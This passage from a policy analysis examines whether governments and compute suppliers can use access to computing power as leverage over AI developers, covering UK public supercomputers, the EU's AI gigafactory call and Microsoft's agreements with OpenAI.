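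At least one start-up seems to have given the government something in return. Cosine, a London company, received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and the programme's venture arm obtained an option to take part in its next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Cosine may have granted the option in exchange for the compute or in a separate deal. Either way, the option is a financial term and does not affect how safely Cosine develops its model.

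### The proposal for tiered access

In 2023, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that larger allocations on Britain's AI Research Resource should carry extra duties, either to demonstrate responsible use or to submit the resulting systems to outside review. They argued that compute is a good place to apply rules because it is centralised, easy to measure and hard to duplicate. They wrote on behalf of a group that included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the Centre for the Governance of AI and one researcher at OpenAI.

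They also suggested that companies should report very large training runs, or perhaps one day need a licence for them, and that compute providers should check who their biggest customers are. Unlike these ideas, tiered access depends on the government owning a computer, because it works by withholding public compute from anyone who refuses the duties.

The 2026 rules set size tiers, but the published terms do not attach the proposed duties to them. The UK government's *AI open access call*, last updated in September 2026, applies the same four criteria to a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as to one 28 times larger. One criterion covers ethical and responsible research, but other applicants judge it, each reading up to five proposals, and they assess a plan before any model exists. Neither the call nor the Access Terms require anyone outside the project to examine the finished model, whatever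 the size of the award, though UKRI could write such a duty into an individual offer letter.

An earlier scheme, the Innovator route, set a condition that grew with the allocation. UKRI held back the full award until the applicant had shown that its work was feasible and could run at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This tested whether applicants could use the machine well, so someone building a dangerous system could pass it easily.

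The government has a reasonable defence, because Whittlestone and colleagues wanted to leave most AI research alone and apply duties only to the most powerful models at leading companies, and nobody could train such a model with 1.4 million GPU-hours. But a user could do considerable harm with far less computing time, for instance by retraining a capable open model for cyber attacks. Requiring outside review of such projects would have been of some use even on a small machine.

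Britain could probably have imposed one. At the $3 per GPU-hour used in the earlier example, a free award of a million GPU-hours is worth $3 million. A start-up would be foolish to refuse the award over a review that cost it $200,000 in staff time and delay, and the government had plenty of other applicants if it did. D is also large for an academic with no budget for commercial cloud services, because the award may be the only way to do the research.

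This gives the government leverage over academics and small firms. It seems to have used that leverage mainly to get useful science and economic growth, the call's stated goals, and to keep results public.

### Why frontier developers stay away

No frontier developer is known to have trained a leading model on a public supercomputer of this kind. Bas and Acelas argued in 2024 that even Europe's leading AI companies were unlikely to do so on the supercomputers shared through EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and other European states. They found that the machines were too small and that a company could get only part of one. The access route meant for AI offered at most 20 per cent of a machine's GPU time in a year, although companies could also apply through other routes.

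Their other reason was that some developers could train models without help from a public body. France's Mistral AI already had access to Microsoft's computing infrastructure, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had built a data centre with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

The difference in size has grown since then, and Colossus 2 has about 100 times as many accelerators as Isambard-AI. Britain has promised £1 billion to expand its public compute twenty-fold over five years, and the EU's planned gigafactories would be the next step up in size. But public compute is still far from passing the test for leverage. If Britain gave one developer all of Isambard-AI free for a year, that would be worth about $143 million at $3 per GPU-hour, while the month of outside testing in the earlier hypothetical case cost the developer $1 billion.

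Public supercomputers are also hard to use on a commercial schedule. On Alps, other urgent work sometimes took most of the system, and a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. Coles and colleagues had to track down faults in the operating system, the network software and the GPU drivers, often with help from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Storage slowed unpredictably when unrelated projects used it. By the end, the model was training at about 80 per cent of ideal efficiency on 4,096 GPUs, so a public centre can learn to do this well. But a frontier developer would lose time during that learning unless another team had already worked through these problems.

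Isambard-AI's rules would put off such a developer even more. The government can pause a project to make room for urgent national needs. Under the Open Access route, rival applicants would read the developer's plans, and a partly random draw might then decide whether it got the compute. If the machine failed, the university would in most cases owe the developer at most £1,000. The developer would also have a duty to publish, which would probably be a greater burden than any safety test for a company whose business depends on keeping its methods secret.

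Most of these obstacles come from how governments allocate computing time for research. Governments could write a different contract for a large commercial customer, which would remove some of the drawbacks for the developer but wouldn't make the developer need the machine.

### Leading by example

A public model might influence frontier developers even if they never rent public GPUs. If a university can be open about its data or build in a safeguard, it is harder for a company to claim that it can't. Customers might then expect the same from every developer, as the Centre for Future Generations hopes.

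BLOOM has been out long enough to give some idea of whether a public model can influence other developers, and the signs are discouraging. Three years after its release, Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that most so-called open models still came without their training data, and that developers often revealed little about the data beyond its size. They named BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, among a handful of exceptions. BLOOM's licence may have had more influence, since restrictions on use like those it contained were becoming more common. That trend had already begun, however, so it's hard to say how much BLOOM added to it.

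Apertus is a better model. Its developers call it the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests in the introduction to their report, but only close to the strongest in the abstract. They also say it sometimes beats models whose developers publish only the weights. These comparisons are with other open models. A company choosing between Apertus and the best closed models would find that Apertus handles only text and that its training run cost a small fraction of theirs.

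Apertus's most persuasive result is probably that its training method largely stopped the model from reciting its training text, even passages that appeared 128 times in it, without making the model noticeably worse at other tasks. A developer that says such a safeguard costs too much now has to explain why a university could afford it. The same goes for respecting website owners' opt-outs, although a developer could reply that it needs the excluded pages to compete at the frontier, and the Apertus results can't show whether that is true.

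Examples like Apertus have little force when the real objection isn't cost. Apertus shows that a developer can publish its training data and methods, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't address the concern that competitors would use them. It also doesn't show that a frontier model can be made safe at low cost. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus may produce false or toxic text and shouldn't be deployed without further testing.

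So far, AI companies have influenced public projects at least as much as public projects have influenced them. The Apertus team built its training code on Nvidia's software, and after trying several models to screen data for later training, it picked one from China's Alibaba. As for uptake, Coles and colleagues mention one modest use of Apertus, which was to polish the prose of their paper.

Governments may gain more influence by using public machines to test models than to train them. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* lists AI safety research first among the purposes, and the government's AI Safety Institute is one of the intended users. Bas and Acelas recommended giving the EU's AI Office its own compute for research on evaluating frontier models. Testing generally takes far less compute than training, so a few thousand GPUs could support a lot of testing. Testers would still need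 developers to give them access to their models, and owning a supercomputer doesn't entitle a government to that access.

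## The EU's AI gigafactories: public money for a share of private facilities

The EU's planned AI gigafactories, a scheme von der Leyen called "akin to a CERN for AI", would be several times larger than any public supercomputer now running in Europe, but the public would own little of them. Industrial consortia would build and run the sites, and the EU and its member states would buy some of the computing time in advance. Governments would therefore bargain mainly as customers rather than as owners, as they would under the Centre's plan.

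### From announcement to call

The €20 billion that von der Leyen announced in February 2025 was part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise up to €200 billion of investment in AI, according to Evertiq's *Second wave of AI factories set to drive EU-wide innovation* (2025). The Commission expected three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each. It had received 76 expressions of interest by the deadline of 20 June 2025, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the Commission had expected four or five participants and got 77 projects for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*. The call was informal, so a company risked little by answering it.

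A formal call took another year. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that runs EuroHPC's programmes, had planned it for the last quarter of 2025, but the EU first had to change the regulation that governs EuroHPC. It did so in January 2026, and the call, for up to seven gigafactories, opened on 30 July 2026. The EU and member states would contribute up to €10 billion, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion. The total is close to the Centre's €31.5 billion budget, but it would be spread over up to seven projects.

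Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* describes the €10 billion as half of what the Commission originally wanted to invest. That may overstate the cut, because the Commission presented the original €20 billion as a fund for sites combining public and private money.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) contains the main rules. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the EU's 19 existing "AI factories" (smaller centres attached to public supercomputers), has about 24,000. The call has two lots, and each project would grow in two phases.

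| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

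Only the phase 1 money is firm, including €1 billion from the EU. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament still have to settle. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution in both phases, but their phase 2 figures are also only indicative. Stan (2026) made the same point on the day of the launch in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Four-fifths of the public money is therefore only planned, although bidders must submit a binding roadmap for reaching full size.

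### What the governments would buy

In its 2025 draft, EuroHPC JU proposed public grants of up to 35 per cent of the computing equipment's cost. Before the call opened, it told member states that bidders could choose between money upfront and an off-take contract, in which the buyer commits to buying a share of a facility's output for several years. The final call allows only off-take. Governments pay nothing until a site passes a technical audit and opens, and then make regular payments for five years at a price agreed in advance.

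The EU's payments can't exceed 17 per cent of a project's IT capital cost. That cost includes chips, memory, storage, networking, racks, the cooling and power systems attached to them, and software, but not the building, land or electricity. With an equal contribution from member states, public funding would normally be up to 34 per cent. States that offer more than the EU must reduce their offers or show that the extra money complies with EU state aid rules.

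EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion, and wants governments to be a "strategic anchor customer". An anchor customer makes an early commitment large enough to help a project raise the rest of its money. Lenders are more willing to finance a data centre that already has a government contract.

Much of the computing time the governments buy would go to uses other than training models. In phase 1, half of their time at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones would go to ready-made services, such as access to existing models for public administrations and small firms. The rest would give developers and researchers managed software platforms or direct access to the chips. For an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, the operator has only a "best-efforts" duty to provide one undivided block of computing power, and both sides must agree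 on the arrangements.

### How many chips that comes to

The 17 per cent limit applies to money, so the governments' share of the chips depends on the price they pay per hour. The Centre's budget gives a way to estimate it. Each GPU in a GB200 superchip costs about €46,500 with its share of the interconnect, and an operator would need about €2.50 per GPU-hour to break even. For each GPU:

Public money: 34% × €46,500 ≈ €15,800

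Hours bought: €15,800 ÷ €2.50 ≈ 6,300

Share of five years: 6,300 ÷ 43,800 ≈ 14%

Governments would get 34 per cent of the hours only if they paid about €1.06 per hour, less than half the break-even price. EuroHPC JU asks bidders for the "exceptional volume discounts" that large long-term customers usually get, but a discount of that size seems unlikely. The table uses 14 per cent as a rough estimate and 34 per cent as a generous ceiling, and assumes that consortia build only the minimum.

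| Minimum size, in H100-equivalents | Whole facility | Governments' share at 14% | Governments' share at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium site, phase 1 | 25,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 5,600 | 13,600 |
| Medium site, phase 2 | 75,000 | 10,500 | 25,500 |
| Large site, phase 2 | 100,000 | 14,000 | 34,000 |
| All seven, phase 1 | 220,000 | 30,800 | 74,800 |
| All seven, phase 2 | 600,000 | 84,000 | 204,000 |

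These numbers look larger than they are because the H100 is an old chip. One GPU in a GB200 does roughly two and a half times as much work, according to Nvidia's published specifications, so a large gigafactory could meet its final minimum with 40,000 of the newer GPUs. The Centre's 400,000 GPUs would equal about ten such sites, rather than the four suggested by a simple chip count. The minimum power for all seven gigafactories totals 930 MW, slightly less than that of Colossus 2 alone.

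Consortia may build more than the minimum, and would have to for the EU to spend its full €5 billion. The seven projects would together need to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment (€5 billion ÷ 0.17), which is nearly all of the €30 billion the Commission hopes to mobilise and would leave very little for buildings. If they did spend that much, the public €10 billion would buy 4 billion GPU-hours at €2.50 each, enough to run about 91,000 of the newer GPUs non-stop for five years. That is less than a quarter of the Centre's cluster, and the EU and the member states would each hold half of the GPU-hours.

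One of the sites could train a serious model, but probably not a frontier one. In three months, a large gigafactory of the minimum final size could supply about 219 million H100-hours, some 36 times what Apertus used. Renting the equivalent 40,000 newer GPUs for that long would cost about €220 million, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that frontier models will cost $1–3 billion each in late 2027, before any gigafactory is likely to open. A site large enough to draw the full public funding might have about 127,000 of the newer GPUs. Renting those for three months would cost around €690 million, which is closer but would probably still be too little by the time the chips arrived.

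The governments' share of one site couldn't support such a run if they spread it evenly through the year. They could try to use it all at once, since 14 per cent of a year is about seven weeks of the whole machine. But the operator would have to take every other customer off the machine for those weeks, and the best-efforts clause doesn't oblige it to do that.

The result of the leverage test is less one-sided here than it was for Isambard-AI. Suppose the EU and all the participating states offered their entire share free to a single frontier developer in return for the month of outside testing that would cost it $1 billion in the earlier example. The phase 1 contracts are worth €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year, so a year of free access wouldn't be enough. With phase 2, the governments could offer up to €2 billion of compute a year, and the developer might well accept.

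This would be a strange way to use the money, though. The compute would be split across seven projects, and the early contracts would largely buy ready-made services that a frontier developer doesn't need. The EU and each contributing state decide separately how to use the time they buy, so one government could offer only a fraction of the €2 billion. Each would also have to turn away the researchers and small firms it was buying the time for. As with any subsidy of this kind, governments could achieve the same effect by offering cash.

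### Postponed deadlines and missing bids

The first deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December, then gave medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. According to El Derecho, a Spanish legal news site, large projects later got until 30 December so that bidders could prepare their proposals.

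Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that the delay was "very regrettable". According to ECO, she said member states had asked for more time to organise financing and contracts for projects worth billions. She hoped the projects could start within a year. Jan Kavalírek of the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace, a telecoms and data-centre company, complained in Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional.

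In the latest count, which Infobae published on 22 October from a report by the news agency Europa Press, unnamed sources said that no country's consortium had yet applied. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest. Bidders had three weeks left under the original deadline and gained nothing by applying early, and the Spanish consortium, which had also not applied, already had government money behind it. Later counts will be hard to follow because in early November EuroHPC JU told everyone with a draft or finished bid in its system to submit it again through new links.

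Deutsche Telekom was considering a joint gigafactory bid but remained wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Other companies seemed more committed. The French operators Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION, and Telia and Nokia have joined with three smaller companies to propose linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Most of these companies run networks or data centres, so they would rent facilities to AI developers.

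Spain's bid shows that a government can get more than a customer's rights if it also invests. The project would cost about €5 billion. Telefónica, Banco Santander and the construction group ACS would together hold 47 per cent of the company, and the AI firm Multiverse Computing 4 per cent. The Spanish government would invest €719 million and own almost all of the rest. Infobae also reports a separate contribution of €300 million to EuroHPC for services.

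As a 48 per cent shareholder, the government could press for conditions on tenants, but the private shareholders could outvote it. The government would also lose money if a large tenant left. If the €719 million pays for its whole stake, the shareholders are putting in about €1.5 billion in total, and the other €3.5 billion would have to come from elsewhere, most likely lenders. Lenders would want to see signed customer contracts, which would be harder to get if the conditions deterred customers.

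Even if the timetable holds from now on, the first sites will open late. The winners will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operations, so a site contracted in the first half of 2027 might not open until the second half of 2028. Expanding to full size would take up to another year after the new EU money became available.

### Who would rent the rest

EuroHPC JU wants the gigafactories to serve researchers, public authorities and companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms. These users would take the computing time governments offer, as they do at Isambard-AI, but they are unlikely to fill a gigafactory at commercial prices. A large site of the minimum final size, with 80 per cent of its capacity rented at €2.50 per GPU-hour, would earn about €700 million a year. Governments would provide roughly €125 million of that. The operator would need the remaining €575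 million from other customers, either a single hyperscaler or the equivalent of 575 start-ups spending €1 million each.

Bidders have found some European demand. České Radiokomunikace has agreements with Multiverse and Germany's Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts, according to Lupa.cz. That is a respectable start for a site of 120 MW or more. But neither company is a frontier developer, so conditions on them would do little to govern the most capable models.

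*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, questions whether Europe will have enough demand for these facilities. Open Future notes that bidders have to show interest from customers, for example with letters of intent, but the customers needn't be European. The companies large enough to make a gigafactory viable will probably include the American firms that already dominate Europe's cloud market. The Commission has described the same pattern in ordinary data centres, whose owners often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because this gives them a faster return.

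Mistral is the European frontier developer most likely to rent at a gigafactory, but it has been arranging its own supply. It had access to Microsoft's infrastructure in 2024, and in June 2025 it announced that it would set up a computing service in France with Nvidia, starting with 18,000 systems of the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Even if each system had only one GPU, that would equal about 45,000 H100s, more than the minimum for a large gigafactory's first phase. Mistral also planned to sell computing to other organisations, which would make it a competitor of the gigafactories. It might still rent space in one, especially if it needed capacity quickly, but a developer with its own data centre and an American cloud partner can refuse terms it dislikes.

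### The conditions on operators and users

Most of the call's many conditions are about keeping the sites under European control. A company controlled from within the EU must coordinate each consortium. The site must be in an EU country, and its own operating data must stay in the EU. Qualified staff of the consortium's coordinator or host must run the critical systems from within the EU. Consortia may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU. They are expected to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software working within four years of opening.

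Users face fewer conditions. The operator must screen requests for access, and a Public Governance Body will monitor who uses each site. This body must approve in advance any agreement with a customer from outside the EU that might raise concerns about Europe's security, autonomy or strategic interests. Work with possible military uses requires tighter security. The projects must also comply with the EU's AI Act and data-protection law.

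None of the minimum requirements sets a safety condition for frontier models, such as a duty for developers to accept outside testing, report dangerous capabilities or delay a release. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and ethics, among other things, but a company selling its model in Europe has to obey the AI Act no matter where it trained the model. EuroHPC JU also mentions safety guardrails and auditing tools, but as optional services for customers.

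The screening rule is the most interesting of these conditions for a government that wants leverage, because it covers the entire facility, including any part that a hyperscaler rents and resells. Governments would provide less than a fifth of the revenue in the example above, so a modest purchase can let them set a rule for every user of the facility. EuroHPC JU could have added a similar rule requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to let outsiders test it.

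Governments can bargain most effectively before they sign the contract. Consortia are competing for the public commitment and need it to attract other investors, so they have reason to accept conditions now. Once a government has promised to pay for five years, it has much less to withhold. Phase 2 gives the EU a second chance to bargain, because the later contracts depend on consortia meeting their obligations as well as on the budget.

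But this is mainly leverage over operators. A frontier developer that disliked the testing rule could rent elsewhere, and the consortium would bear the loss. The call already offers concessions to global companies that rent capacity and resell it as their own service. They can keep control of that service and may be exempt from the sovereignty and data-location rules. EuroHPC JU says it wants an inclusive commercial ecosystem, and that specialised cloud companies can help a site become viable early on. The EU thus relaxed the conditions it cared about most for the customers it most needed, though it kept the screening of users.

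The European AI Forum, which says it represents over 3,000 European AI companies, had asked the EU to reject any consortium dominated by a non-European hyperscaler, give European users priority, and require prior approval for every allocation to a company from outside the EU (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). The final rules only partly meet these requests. A European must lead each consortium, and the Public Governance Body can block some foreign customers, but the call is open to users from all over the world, and hyperscalers can be anchor customers.

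Competition law also discourages individual governments from steering the projects. To avoid state aid problems, the EU doesn't want the choice of winners to count as any one state's decision, so member states have no role in judging the bids. In answer to their questions, EuroHPC JU warned that a state could gain too much influence over which consortia it funds even by limiting its financial commitment to projects in a single country. States can decide how to use the computing time they buy, but they don't control the rest.

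### Dependence on American chips

Nearly all the advanced chips would presumably come from American companies. After a trade deal between the EU and the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware", in the words of the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A letter of intent usually doesn't guarantee delivery, and the US government could still restrict exports.

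EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European hardware by phase 2, if they judge it mature and competitive enough, but doesn't require them to use it. The Commission hopes steady demand from the gigafactories will help European companies design AI processors and eventually lead to those processors being made in the EU, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. That could reduce dependence on foreign hardware in time, but probably not for the first generation of sites.

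This dependence matters most during a shortage of computing capacity, when D is large. Such a shortage is often a shortage of chips, and the gigafactories would then be competing for deliveries with hyperscalers and frontier developers, which are much bigger customers. A consortium that already had its chips would be in a strong position for a while, but one still waiting for phase 2 equipment might have to wait until the larger customers' orders were filled.

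### The argument over the name

Von der Leyen said in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission has also used the comparison for AI for Science. Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison for both the gigafactories and AI for Science, which they describe as largely a bundle of calls for research funding. The gigafactories fall short on the features of CERN that they list. The public money comes through contracts of six and a half years rather than a treaty, as at CERN. Private companies would supply most of the capital and control the sites, and there would be up to seven projects instead of one central laboratory.

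ITPro quotes the Commission's Virkkunen as calling access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", and reports that the scheme will be the world's largest public-private partnership for trustworthy AI. According to the call, the sites are left to industry because they cost billions and have to remain financially sustainable. That is a fair reason for choosing a model different from CERN's.

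The critics are right that the CERN name doesn't fit, but a closer copy of CERN wouldn't necessarily have more power over developers that had never needed its computers.

The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 announced a separate programme for developing models, the Frontier AI Initiative, which would bring together leading European companies and researchers to speed up work on frontier AI. The initiative could give governments more say over the resulting models than the gigafactories do, because whoever funds a project can require openness or outside testing from the start. Those terms would bind only the participants, most of whom would be European, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have no need to join.

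## Microsoft and OpenAI: what a dominant compute supplier obtained

Microsoft has supplied most of a frontier developer's compute, which no government has done. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025. If supplying a large share of a developer's compute lets the supplier set terms, Microsoft should have been able to do so, and it did obtain valuable terms. But it also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, sold OpenAI's models to its own business customers and came to own more than a quarter of the company, so compute can't explain everything it received.

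### Five agreements in seven years

The companies announced the main terms at each step but left out much of the detail. OpenAI (2019) and Microsoft (2019) described the first agreement, and OpenAI (2023) and Microsoft (2023) described its expansion. Microsoft (2025) announced the changes of January 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced the restructuring that October, and Microsoft (2026) announced the latest amendment.

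In the table, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API is the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-term goal. In 2019, OpenAI described it as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each at the level of a world expert.

| Agreement | What Microsoft supplied | What it received or kept | What it gave up |
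|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion; jointly developed AI supercomputers | Exclusive cloud role; first place as OpenAI's commercial partner | Nothing announced |
| January 2023 | Billions more; larger supercomputers | Exclusive cloud supply for research, products and API; OpenAI's models for its own products | Nothing announced |
| January 2025 | More Azure capacity | First refusal on new capacity; until 2030, a share of revenue, rights to OpenAI's technology and an exclusive API | Exclusivity on new capacity |
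| October 2025 | Support for turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation | A 27% stake; a further $250 billion of Azure orders; rights to models and products until 2032; freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI | First refusal; some limits on OpenAI's work with other companies |
| April 2026 | A continuing role as main cloud partner | A licence until 2032; a capped revenue share until 2030; first launch of products on Azure; an end to its own payments to OpenAI | The exclusive licence; the exclusive API |

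In 2019 OpenAI needed money to pay for computing more than it needed Microsoft's computers in particular. It had used Azure since 2016 and had also worked with Google's cloud, according to GeekWire, so it had another possible supplier. OpenAI said that its work required a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to raise the money would have changed its focus. It chose instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

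Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the New York Times that much of the investment was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. The deal therefore looked rather like the conditional subsidy described earlier, with a company paying for it. D, the value of capacity that OpenAI couldn't get elsewhere, was probably small. The billion dollars acted as a discount, although Microsoft could also hope for a return on it. K, the cost of the condition, was small too, because a laboratory with hardly any products loses little by promising to use one cloud.

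By 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft much more. Microsoft had built several supercomputers for it and said the first, announced in 2020, ranked among the world's top five. OpenAI trained all its models on these machines. Moving elsewhere would have taken time even if no contract had forbidden it, so D had grown along with the amount of compute.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Exclusive supply didn't give Microsoft a say in who ran OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on that board and, according to press reports at the time, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

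Three days later, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Microsoft was willing to employ the rest of OpenAI's staff too, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board was replaced. Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

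Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees gave them a better alternative to staying, so the board faced losing nearly all of them. Microsoft isn't known to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing. Its compute did make the offer more attractive, because Microsoft owned the machines on which these people had trained their models. But it also had rights to OpenAI's technology and enough money to pay several hundred expensive researchers.

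The episode casts some doubt on the hope that a powerful supplier would make AI development safer. In January 2023, OpenAI had presented the non-profit's control as a way to raise capital while still prioritising safety. Ten months later, Microsoft helped to defeat the non-profit's board. The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it and had not cited safety as a reason for removing him, so Microsoft did not exactly overrule a safety decision. But Microsoft had a large investment to protect and products that relied on OpenAI's models.

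Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at the partnership the following month. City AM's *CMA clears probe into Microsoft's OpenAI investment* reports that the CMA accepted that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since the 2019 investment. The CMA wanted to know whether that influence had become de facto control. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* mentions Altman's dismissal and return as a particular concern.

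The CMA's *Full text decision* of March 2025 concludes that Microsoft still had only influence over OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had recently come to rely less on Microsoft for compute. The law firm Macfarlanes quotes the CMA as saying one change might reduce Microsoft's ability to "use compute supply to exert pressure on OpenAI". This is some of the best evidence that compute itself gave Microsoft leverage, because the CMA could demand documents from both companies. The CMA also listed compute separately from Microsoft's investment and its rights to OpenAI's technology, as Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* notes.

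Microsoft's leverage still had limits. OpenAI negotiated with Apple over adding ChatGPT features to Apple's devices and released features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA took both as signs that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's interests. Its overall verdict deserves a little caution because critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected the government had pressed regulators to put economic growth first.

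### How other suppliers changed the bargain

Exclusivity became a problem for OpenAI once Microsoft couldn't supply enough computing capacity. Heise's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* reports that Altman had complained several times about the shortage. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the relationship grew tense as OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could provide.

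Microsoft was building quickly. Its net property and equipment grew from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Yet in October 2025 its executives still expected to be short of cloud capacity until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*).

A shortage strengthens only a supplier with capacity to spare, and Microsoft had promised to be OpenAI's sole source of compute but couldn't supply all that OpenAI needed. If Microsoft had insisted on exclusivity, OpenAI would have had to train smaller models or serve fewer customers, and Microsoft would have lost money too, as a shareholder and as a seller of those models. The condition was the same as in 2019, but K had become much larger.

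The January 2025 agreement gave Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy it elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. The need for approval suggests that the earlier contract had tightly restricted OpenAI.

The new terms came with the announcement of Stargate, the data-centre venture. Its equity funders were OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, while Microsoft was only a technology partner, according to Data Center Dynamics. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 GW of Stargate capacity. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, signed contracts with OpenAI that year worth up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI also arranged to run services on Google's cloud. In October Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in the same agreement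 that brought it the $250 billion of Azure orders. By then the right was probably worth much less to Microsoft than the orders.

In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 GW of capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). That capacity is more than four times the power of the Centre for Future Generations' proposed cluster. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

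Microsoft thought Amazon's deal with OpenAI might breach its own contract and considered suing both companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Quartz (2026). It didn't sue, and the April amendment loosened its contract to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft might have won in court, but a long dispute with its largest AI customer would have been costly.

OpenAI kept buying from Microsoft after it gained other suppliers. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, then $10 billion in the following quarter. These sums include OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft doesn't report separately, but Azure sales presumably grew as well. Microsoft therefore seems to be supplying OpenAI with more compute than ever while imposing fewer restrictions on it, so in the leverage test q rose and D fell.

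Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. The $10 billion was nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted business still to deliver, and OpenAI's October order would account for 40 per cent of it. A threat to cut off a customer of that size would frighten Microsoft's shareholders. Microsoft has started to spread its risk by using its own and other companies' models, and it owns a stake in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

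### Compute, cash or shares?

Microsoft's restrictions on OpenAI mostly disappeared between January 2025 and April 2026, but Microsoft remained a major shareholder and kept a capped revenue share and a non-exclusive licence. Over the same period, OpenAI came to need Microsoft's computers less, and also its cash, because OpenAI's revenue and access to investors were growing. The restrictions may have depended on Microsoft's compute and the surviving terms on its money, but these events don't separate the two effects.

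Microsoft also traded away some of its restrictions on OpenAI. The October 2025 agreement is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI also wanted Microsoft, as an investor, to support its change of legal form. Microsoft gave that support, gave up its right of first refusal and received the Azure orders in a single package, so nobody outside the negotiations can say what each part was worth.

Comparing Microsoft with OpenAI's other backers is more informative, though these contracts are mostly confidential too. CoreWeave supplied compute without buying a stake in OpenAI. It isn't known to have obtained a share of OpenAI's revenue or rights to its models, and under their first contract it gave OpenAI $350 million of CoreWeave stock. Amazon supplied well under half of OpenAI's compute, but it offered a large investment and got exclusive distribution of an OpenAI product.

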